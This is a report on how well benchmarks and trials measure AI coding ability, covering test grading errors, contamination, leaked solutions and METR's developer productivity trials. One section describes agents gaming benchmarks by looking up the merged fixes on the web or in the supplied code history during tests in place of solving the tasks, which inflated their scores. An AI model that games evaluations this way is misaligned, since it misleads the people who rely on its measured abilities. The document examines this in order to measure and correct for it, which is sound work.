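The agent passed the tests from the original pull requests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its attempts, each at a different task, and judged that a project could merge none of them without substantial extra work.

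| Problem | Among 11 attempts that failed the tests | Among 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Only one of the four passing attempts got the main function wrong, so the tests did reasonably well at checking it, as intended. In other respects, the passing attempts were about as flawed as the failing ones, though four attempts are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

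METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make an attempt mergeable, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That implies about 48 minutes for the ones that had failed. The maintainers had taken about 78 minutes per task to do the work from scratch. So a success rate of zero is misleading too. The agent had arguably done a good part of the job on the passing attempts, and a strict standard gives it no credit for that, while the tests credit it with the whole task. (METR calls these repair times very rough, and the people who made the estimates were not the original developers.)

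Both projects have unusually high standards for documentation and testing, and the agent had only basic tools. METR also points out a selection effect in its sample, which included only changes with many good tests. Such changes may have a clearer scope than most, so the agent might have passed fewer than 38% of a more typical set.

### Maintainers review patches that passed

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four project maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which are three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The patches covered 95 of its 500 tasks and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing whether a person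 or an AI had written it. METR told them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents.

Code review is partly a matter of taste, so maintainers would reject some patches however good they were. To find out how many, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

METR uses that 68% as a baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 50%, meaning that they accept its patches half as often as the human ones. The test scores need no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

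METR's counts imply that the five models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks on average, and that the maintainers would have merged their work on about 21%. Adjusting the merge rate by dividing it by 0.68 raises it to about 31%. METR puts the average gap between tests and maintainers at 24.2 percentage points after the adjustment, down from 34.9. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

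The baseline comes from only 47 human patches, and METR's margins of error don't include the uncertainty in it. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so the gap could be between about 18 and 30 points, which would be large even at the lower end.

To check whether the maintainers were rejecting good work over minor problems, METR also asked them how far each patch had got towards being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were rated 80% or more. When METR counted every AI patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their test scores.

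The reasons for rejection differed between models. Some patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which means the tests had missed a real fault. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks, 61 and 60, so a company choosing between them by test score would not have seen that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

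METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject valid work. Maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, across 27 tasks, and found a valid one on only one task. That sample was small and not random, and the flawed tests that OpenAI found in its earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified suggest that false negatives may be more common. People had also screened the benchmark's tests for this fault, which few companies will have done for their own merge history.

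The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so a company can't correct its own pass rate by subtracting METR's 24 points.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally get review comments and revise. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also lacked the automated checks they normally rely on, and they may have recognized some of the old human patches. Newer models might do better.

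The missing round of feedback matters for an automation share because giving feedback takes time. If one comment from a reviewer makes a rejected patch acceptable, AI has done nearly all the work, but if the reviewer has to go back and forth for an hour, AI may have saved very little time. METR suggests comparing how long agents and people take to reach a finished patch, which would capture this difference better than a single verdict on a first draft.

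### Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which found faults that mostly make models look worse than they are. The pass rate of leading models on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. The report also withdraws OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark, made in February 2026 when OpenAI ended its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

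An automated filter checked each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts at it, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In the first, AI agents with access to the code ran the tests and investigated common failures, and a researcher made the final decision. This found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Both counts exclude any broken tasks that the filter missed.

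| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests require details of the implementation that the prompt doesn't mention | Too low |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests check requirements that an agent couldn't reasonably infer | Too low |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt points to the wrong behavior or contradicts the tests | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check too little, so incomplete work passes | Too high |

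Low coverage was the problem the human engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that an agent can't solve 15% to 24% of the tasks because the request is ambiguous or the tests are too narrow. Some tests, for example, require the exact class names the original developers chose.

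The 80.3% pass rate is hard to interpret with so many faulty tasks. If the engineers are right that 34.1% of the tasks are faulty, only 65.9% are sound. A model that passes 80.3% must then have passed faulty tasks amounting to at least 14.4% of the benchmark. It may have done so because the tests were too lenient, because it guessed what they checked for, or because it had seen the answers before. Its success rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 70%, if it passed every faulty task, to 100%.

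OpenAI attributes the faults to the tasks' origin. People wrote the issues and pull requests to work with each other, often through long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, merged code and tests don't always fit together as a self-contained exercise. A developer writes tests to check one specific change and has no reason to make them fair to every other way of solving the problem.

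This applies at least as much to a company that replays its own pull requests. In the open-source projects in METR's first study, all the discussion was public, and METR was confident that an agent could solve the tasks without private knowledge. At a company, the requirement that explains a test may have come up in a meeting or a chat message. The engineer knew about it, but the specification may leave it out.

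OpenAI hopes experienced developers will now write benchmarks specifically for testing models. This should make grading more reliable, but tasks written for a test are not a sample of the work a company actually did.

### Grading for what a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode, from the company behind the coding agent Devin, is a benchmark of this kind. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would refuse a change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is based on how many criteria it meets, weighted by importance.

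The graders are designed to reduce both kinds of error. If the agent chose different names from the original developers, a language model can adapt the tests to match. The graders also run the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, because a test that passes there can't detect the bug. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the grader, then writes a valid solution with a different design to check whether the grader accepts it.

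In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. The solution still fails a blocker, because if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of a multi-line warning will go there. Another maintainer might have accepted this solution. METR's maintainers disagreed with about a third of their own projects' merges.

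Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) covers 55% more repositories and has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements that an agent should be able to infer. For instance, a request may mention a bug in one piece of code when a parallel piece has the same bug, and a thorough agent would fix both.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score so far, 49.1%, according to Anthropic's launch figures as reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The table also shows how several models did on the previous version.

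| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

A mergeable solution can still lose points on minor criteria, so the model's score of 49.1% is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. The share that clears every blocker is at least as high as the score and probably higher.

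The benchmark's standard may also be stricter than the one projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. Cognition says its audits often found subtle problems in the merged versions, including a security vulnerability in one. If some of those merged changes would fail the criteria, dividing each model's result by a human baseline, as METR did, would raise every result.

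The tasks are also deliberately hard, so the scores can't be used as the share of work that can be automated. Each of the eight models that Cognition tested on both versions lost between 9 and 27 points when the tasks and criteria changed. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among them.

Still, the difference between passing tests and doing acceptable work seems to extend beyond 2025 models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six current models real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

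### How grading error combines with selection bias

How much a grader adds to a replay's selection bias, or offsets it, depends on three rates. Let *a* be the share of attempts that a reviewer would accept. Let *w* be the share of unacceptable attempts that the grader passes, and *m* the share of acceptable attempts that it fails. Then

pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)w

and subtracting *a* gives the grading error:

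(1 − a)w − am

METR's March study gives a rough estimate of *w*. If about 31% of the attempts were acceptable, 56% passed the tests, and the tests rejected almost no acceptable ones, then the tests passed roughly 35% of the unacceptable attempts. There is no equally good figure for *m*, so the 20% in the next table is invented.

The company in the original worked example had a true automation share of 30.6%, and AI succeeded on 80% of the company's replayable work. The table shows what it would report with different graders.

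| Grader | Bad work it passes | Good work it fails | Reported score | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0% | 0% | 80% | +49.4 points |
| Too lenient | 35% | 0% | 87% | +56.4 points |
| Too strict | 0% | 20% | 64% | +33.4 points |
| Both faults | 35% | 20% | 71% | +40.4 points |

In this example, grading error changes the result by up to 16 points, but selection bias is always the larger error. A lenient grader can add at most 20 points, because only 20% of the attempts are bad. A strict grader could fully cancel the selection bias only by rejecting more than 60% of the good work. With a less biased sample, the two errors could cancel much more easily.

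The same grader can overstate a weak model's performance and understate a strong one's, because weak models produce more bad work for it to pass by mistake and strong models produce more good work for it to reject. If it passes 35% of unacceptable work (*w*) and rejects 20% of acceptable work (*m*), the score is too high when fewer than about 64% of attempts are acceptable and too low when more are. An older model with 30% acceptable work would score 48.5%, and the newest one, with 80%, would score 71%. A real improvement of 50 points would be measured as 22.5 points.

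That calculation assumes that the error rates stay the same as models improve, which may not hold. If AI companies train models to pass automated tests, the models could get better at passing without improving as much at the rest of the job. *w* would then rise, and the pass rate could exaggerate progress instead. METR found some evidence for this in its March study, where test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' adjusted acceptance rates. But the difference was only marginally significant, and it shrank to 4.1 points, far from statistically significant, when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time.

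Reducing one error can increase the other. Keeping only changes with thorough tests should lower *w*, but it also excludes more of the company's work. Google's rule against tests that require guessing a name lowers *m*, but it also narrows the sample.

A company can correct the grading without dropping any tasks by having its engineers review a random sample of attempts, including some that failed the tests. Suppose 80% of an agent's attempts in a replay pass the tests, and the reviewers accept 60% of the passing attempts and 10% of the failing ones. The corrected success rate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. The company could measure how strict the reviewers are by mixing in some of its own merged patches, unlabeled. The 50% would still apply only to changes that the company could replay.

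## Tests for memorized and leaked solutions

An agent can also produce an acceptable patch because it has already seen the solution. Engineers have already solved every task in a replay, and their solutions usually still exist somewhere. A success that depends on seeing one of them doesn't indicate how well the agent will do on new tasks, which nobody has solved yet. In the formula for grading error, such a success raises the reported value *g* without raising the true value *s*.

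### Three routes to the answer

In the example of the invented accounting-software company, a model might have trained on the merged change to large exports or on related material, such as a later version of the program or release notes announcing that large exports now arrive by email. Either would be contamination. The agent might also find the finished change during the test, on the web or in a code history that runs past the starting point, which would be leakage.

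A model can train on a fix without ever reading the pull request, because later versions of the repository may still contain the fix. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI developers collect recent snapshots of repositories to keep their training data fresh, and these snapshots include every old fix that has not been removed. The paper examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found that The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training, contains over 85% of their source repositories. More than half of the benchmarks' fixes were still present in the repositories' code.

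| Route | Public code | An ordinary company's private code | An AI developer's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the change | Open | Closed, unless the AI developer received the code | Depends on what the developer trains on |
| Training on discussion or later versions | Open | Closed on the same condition | Depends on what the developer trains on |
| Finding the answer during the test | Open | Open through later history and internal tools | Open through later history and internal tools |

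Using private code does not prevent the problem in the last row. Meta's search services index only the latest code, so an agent working from an old snapshot with those services switched on could look up the finished change.

### Why OpenAI withdrew SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding signs of contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them involved Django, a popular tool for building websites, and its hidden tests required a new parameter that the request did not explicitly mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included information from the release notes of a later Django version and correctly identified that version as the one that introduced the parameter.

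OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task's description, the engineers' patch and the tests, and it could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much specific information the models gave beyond what the questions had supplied. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answers in its questions, a second judge checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people reviewed the ones OpenAI published.

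All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix, including the class and method names. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another patch word for word. Given only a task's ID, Gemini gave details of the description, the corrected code and the line numbers of the change. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks this worked on, so the test shows that all three models were contaminated but not how much contamination raised their scores.

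The other reason for the withdrawal was the faulty tests that OpenAI found in its audit of 138 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 35.5% of the tasks had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults. The combined rate of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. The audit found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

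The two problems interact, because a test that requires an unstated name blocks an agent that works only from the request, but not one that remembers the name. OpenAI had described 82 of the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for anyone. A model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 95.0%, according to developer-reported results compiled by Morph, a company that sells AI coding tools, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. Memory is the obvious explanation, though some of the tasks may have been more solvable than the auditors thought.

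### How much memory adds to a score

Even if a model can recite a fix, it might have solved the problem without memorizing it. Researchers have tried to measure how much difference memorization makes, with mixed results.

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, asked models to name the faulty file from the bug description alone. The best result on SWE-bench Verified was 76%. On repositories outside the benchmark, it was 53%, as *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports. The gap suggests memorization, but the 53% is a reason not to attribute every correct answer to it, because bug reports often contain good clues.

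Another way to test for memorization is to disguise the code. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, reordered the code within files and rewrote passages near the bug, all without changing what the program did. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused most of the drop. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same patch because it could no longer go directly to the familiar files.

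Models might do worse on disguised code only because it is harder to read. Chen and colleagues tested this by repeating the experiment on 110 tasks created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, one of the four models. The model solved the same number with and without the disguise, 19 tasks (17.27%). This is weak evidence against the explanation because the sample is small. The disguise had reduced the same model's successes on SWE-bench Verified by about a quarter, and a similar drop here would be fewer than five tasks.

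A model can also score well because it knows the codebase, without knowing the answer. An engineer who has used Django for years finds the right file quickly too, and a model's knowledge of Django will help with next year's Django bugs. It won't help with a company's private code, though, so a score from famous public projects can mislead that company even if the model has memorized no solutions.

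Wu and colleagues instead dropped the tasks that a model had probably trained on. On tasks of medium difficulty, this cut the success rates of the ten leading entries by more than 20% of their original values. The loss shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, a change they attribute to newer models generalizing better. Their filter may also have selected for difficulty. It kept a task if its fix was no longer in the code by the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, and code that engineers soon replace may be unusual in other ways.

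Some newer benchmarks have found little sign of memorization. *DDBench* (2026), which uses public bugs in distributed systems, compared 204 successful patches with the real fixes and found that 44 shared no lines with them. Most of the rest overlapped only partly. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found similarly low overlap on its tasks. These comparisons can detect copying, but they can miss cases where a model remembers the idea behind a fix and writes it differently.

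### Answers found during the test

In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool and a model called Composer, published an audit of leakage, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 attempting SWE-Bench Pro, one for each public task. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the attempt passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out.

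In 57% of all transcripts, the agent had found the merged change or the corrected file on the public web. In 9%, it had found the fix in the code history supplied with the task. Sometimes the test environment revealed that a fix existed. One agent couldn't reproduce a bug from 2019 because the machine had a newer version of the program installed. It inferred that somebody had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

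Cursor then removed the history and blocked internet access, except for downloads of software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study.

Opus retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, but it could apparently have solved around three quarters of those tasks without it. Those successes cover about 55% of all the tasks. If Opus could not have solved any of them unaided, its score would have fallen to about 32% without access to the fixes, but it fell only 14 points, to 73%. Looking up the fix was often just the quickest way to finish. Deducting every suspicious success therefore overcorrects for leakage, and rerunning the tasks in a sealed environment is a better correction.

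Part of the drop to the sealed score of 73.0% may reflect the loss of ordinary help, such as online documentation and old changes. The model also tried to find the answer more often when Cursor's prompt told it to keep working without stopping. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, which also affects the sealed score.

Leaked solutions can distort measured progress between models as well as their individual scores. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark in several programming languages, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under the usual conditions (91.2% to 76.3%) but by only 6.0 points in the sealed environment. More than half of the apparent progress between the two came from access to answers. The older model's score barely fell when Cursor sealed the environment. More capable agents are better at finding solutions, so a leak that didn't affect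 last year's replay can make this year's unreliable.

### Public and private code compared

If contamination inflates scores on public code, models should do worse on code they can't have seen. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) allows this comparison with a public set of 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories and a commercial set of 276 tasks from 18 private repositories obtained from startups. The researchers chose public projects whose licenses might discourage AI companies from training on the code.

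| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (highest effort) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

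The first four rows come from the original paper, which limited each attempt to 50 turns and $2. The last four are 2026 results from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, with the commercial scores as Morph reproduces them. All four models used the same agent software on both sets. Mixing the two groups distorts the gap between public and private scores. Morph's table lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on public code and 9.1% on private code, a gap of 33.6 points, but the public figure is from a later run with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. The gap is 8.5 points under equal limits.

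Every model did worse on private code, although the difference for Opus 4.6 is within the margin of error. Contamination is one plausible explanation for the gap, but there are others.

Differences between the repositories could alone produce a gap of this size. On some public repositories in SWE-Bench Pro, every model scored below 10%, while on others some models exceeded 50%. Eleven projects are a small sample when projects vary that much. A startup's code may also have thinner documentation and more custom components. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of navigating enterprise code.

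The task descriptions could also affect scores. On the public set, people added written requirements and the names used in the tests. Without these additions, GPT-5 fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Opus 4.1 from 22.7% to 8.2%. If the commercial descriptions were even slightly less complete, scores would drop for a reason unrelated to memorization.

Some direct evidence also suggests that contamination isn't the main cause. When OpenAI tested models for memorization of SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch. Leakage doesn't fit the pattern well either, because GPT-5.4 has the largest gap between public and private code in the table, yet GPT models' scores generally fell less than those of the newest Claude models when Cursor sealed the environment.

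Disguising both sets of code, as Chen and colleagues did with SWE-bench Verified, would help separate these explanations. If the public scores fell towards the private ones, familiarity would be the likely cause of the gap. For a company that only wants to predict how a model will do on its own private code, the commercial score is the better guide whatever the cause, because the model will be unfamiliar with that code too.

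### When the AI developer replays its own code

Unlike the startups, an AI developer owns both the test and the training data, so its models may have trained on its code even if no one else can see it. Before trusting a replay, the developer has to find out whether training included its repository, internal documents that discuss the changes, or records of agents working on the code. The agent records could be the most damaging. If an agent wrote a merged change and the developer later trained a model on that successful session, the replay would test the model on a task it had already practiced.

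Developers may train on the changes they replay, but this needs to be checked. They also have reasons to keep internal code out of training, since a public model might reveal it. The relevant disclosures only partly answer the question. OpenAI ran its OpenAI PRs test without web browsing, which guards against leakage but not contamination. Cognition states in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that its training tasks share no repositories with SWE-Bench Pro. A similar statement about a developer's own repository would be valuable if it also covered the underlying model's earlier training text.

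Cursor has disclosed that it trains on real use. According to a daily.dev summary, it turns users' interactions with Composer into training signals and releases an updated model about every five hours. Cursor's private benchmark, CursorBench, also comes from real coding sessions, and an outsider can't tell whether any session is in both the training data and the benchmark. Wu and colleagues' method can't be used to check, because it needs a public code history. Cursor could search its training data for the text of each patch.

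### What the remedies cost

Removing later history protects against leaked solutions without discarding any tasks. Superconductor, which sells tools for running coding agents, removed only the history after the starting point, so agents could still consult old changes as an engineer would. It also blocked GitHub. When it repeated its tests, it found no trace of later changes in the agents' logs. The Center for AI Safety used similar measures on SWE-Bench Pro and warns that stronger models may find other ways around them. These measures don't affect what a model learned in training.

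Private holdouts, meaning tasks the evaluator never publishes, avoid contamination as long as they stay private. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* keeps 76 of its 100 tasks private, and engineers wrote all of them from scratch, so no earlier solution exists. A company that wants to sample its past work can instead use its own merged changes, which remain a good holdout until the company sends them to an AI developer that may train on them.

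Evaluators can also drop the tasks that a model seems to remember. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7 on three public benchmarks, according to *SWE Atlas*. The remaining tasks may be harder or more obscure than the dropped ones.

The remedy that excludes the most tasks is to use only changes made after the model's training cutoff. Suppose a company merges 6,000 changes a year and can replay 3% of them, about the share that survived in SWE-bench and in one of Microsoft's batches. Three years of history would give 540 tasks, but only 90 if the model's training ended six months ago. At a pass rate of 60%, the margin of error would grow from about 4 percentage points to about 10.

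The mix of work also changes over time. Suppose that moving programs to a new logging system made up 20% of the replayable changes over three years but 60% in the last six months, when it was the company's main project. If AI succeeds on 90% of these changes and 55% of the others, it would score 62% on the whole history and 76% on the last six months. The increase would come entirely from the larger share of logging changes, but a manager might take it as evidence that contamination was not a problem.

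Public benchmarks face the same difficulty. *SWE-rebench* (2025) collects tasks automatically to avoid contamination, and its first benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 repositories. Chen and colleagues consider such dated collections too small and too uniform to represent real work. In their own tests, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of the 110 recent tasks. It still solved 35.6% of SWE-bench Verified when the code was disguised, so the recent tasks are probably harder in themselves.

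Recent changes are also more likely to have been written by AI, and the merged record includes agents' successes but few of their failures. The cutoff therefore removes solutions the model may have memorized but biases the sample toward work that AI can already do.

Training cutoffs are also less clear than they sound. A change merged in June may follow a design that engineers discussed in January, and that discussion could be in the training data. A model that its developer updates every few hours hardly has a cutoff. Because each new model has a later cutoff, the evaluator has to keep replacing the tasks, which makes it difficult to compare models over time.

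A company can keep its older tasks if it uses the recent ones to estimate how much contamination raises a model's score. This requires an older model whose training ended before any of the tasks existed. Suppose the new model passes 80% of the older tasks and 68% of the recent ones, while the old model passes 50% and 45%. The old model can't have memorized either group, so its 5-point drop suggests that the recent tasks are harder. The new model drops by 12 points, so the other 7 are a rough estimate of the effect of contamination, and its corrected score on the older tasks would be 73%. This assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. With only 90 recent tasks, a 7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

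## Controlled trials with working developers

Researchers can avoid contamination by testing AI on developers' upcoming work in a randomized controlled trial, because a model can't remember or look up the solution to a task that nobody has done yet. Developers list tasks they are about to do, and the researchers randomly choose whether they may use AI for each one. The researchers compare how long the two groups of tasks take.

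Listing tasks in advance also avoids much of the survivorship bias in a merge history, because a task enters the sample before anyone knows whether it will end in a merged change. The list also fixes what the trial measures. Some earlier studies counted pull requests or lines of code, and AI can raise both without anyone getting more done, for instance if developers split the same work into smaller pull requests.

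But the coin flip determines only how a developer does a listed task. Developers still choose which tasks to list and whether to take part. The formula for selection bias therefore still applies, with *r* as the probability that a task is listed and *s* replaced by AI's effect on how long the task takes.

### METR's trial in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each, in large open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

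Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The 19% comes from a regression that adjusts for how hard each task was:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F

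*T* is the time the task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast, made before the coin flip, of the time it would take without AI. The percentage change is e^β − 1. A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, 34%, because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be somewhat harder. The regression gives a ten-minute task the same weight as a two-hour one, so the 19% is an average over tasks, not hours.

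Screen recordings show that with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, which may explain where some of the time went. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. They also said the tools lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay for the program to still work with older data.

This result is dated, since the tools in the trial are several generations old. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as also getting harder to measure. The 39-point gap between developers' estimates and the measured effect in this trial still matters, because many claims about AI's effect on productivity rest on developers' own estimates.

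### Short tasks, and only programming

METR asked developers to list tasks of at most two hours and to break up longer ones where possible. One developer described the resulting tasks as normal work "sampled from the small end." The trial left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. But it included some work that most replays miss, since about half of the tasks had no formal entry in the project's own records.

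Becker and colleagues think these rules may have favored tasks with a clearer scope than usual, but they don't know which way that biased the result. AI probably does better on such tasks, but so do expert developers, which leaves AI less to add. Leaving out vague work tends to raise a replay score, but in a trial it could raise or lower the measured benefit, because a trial compares work done with AI to work done without it.

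The choice of tasks may also help explain why other trials found the opposite. Becker and colleagues cite two trials in which researchers set the tasks. AI made developers 21% faster in one and 56% faster in the other. In the second, developers built a very basic web server, which probably resembles much of the models' training data. The developers in these trials also knew the code less well, so the tasks are only part of the explanation.

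A little survivorship bias also remained. Developers dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because they proved too hard, and failed to finish another 13. This bias probably didn't cause the slowdown, because developers said they hadn't dropped tasks because of the AI rule, and those who finished everything they had committed to were still 21% slower with AI. The trial also counted 27 tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the study, using an estimate for the missing review time. A replay of merged changes would have excluded these tasks.

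### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) and explain why they don't trust them.

| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
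| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The ten developers who returned appear to have gone from a slowdown to a speed-up, though they may not be representative of the original 16. Both new intervals include zero.

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided listing tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

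Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer lists only the nine short tasks, the trial will find no effect.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's benefit to these developers. It also says that withholding seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The bias could still be large, as in the invented case, where one task out of ten accounts for the entire saving.

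There were also problems after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. If an agent works for an hour and needs ten minutes of a developer's attention, either figure could be recorded. Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so tasks that took the same time weren't always done equally well.

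METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more definite and says that newer models bring "material acceleration." That seems likely given what developers told METR, but the measured times alone can't establish it. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to account for the missing tasks and developers and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that lean towards high speed-ups and doesn't offer the figure as a best guess.

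The developers left out work that AI does well, which made the measured benefit too low. In a replay, people usually fear the opposite selection problem. The trial's bias also tends to grow as AI improves, because developers are less willing to give up a better tool.

### Other ways to measure the speed-up

METR has considered several new designs, including shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments that assign each developer to use AI on every task or on none. The second design would remove developers' reason to withhold particular tasks, but even fewer people would agree to take part, and the estimates would be less precise.

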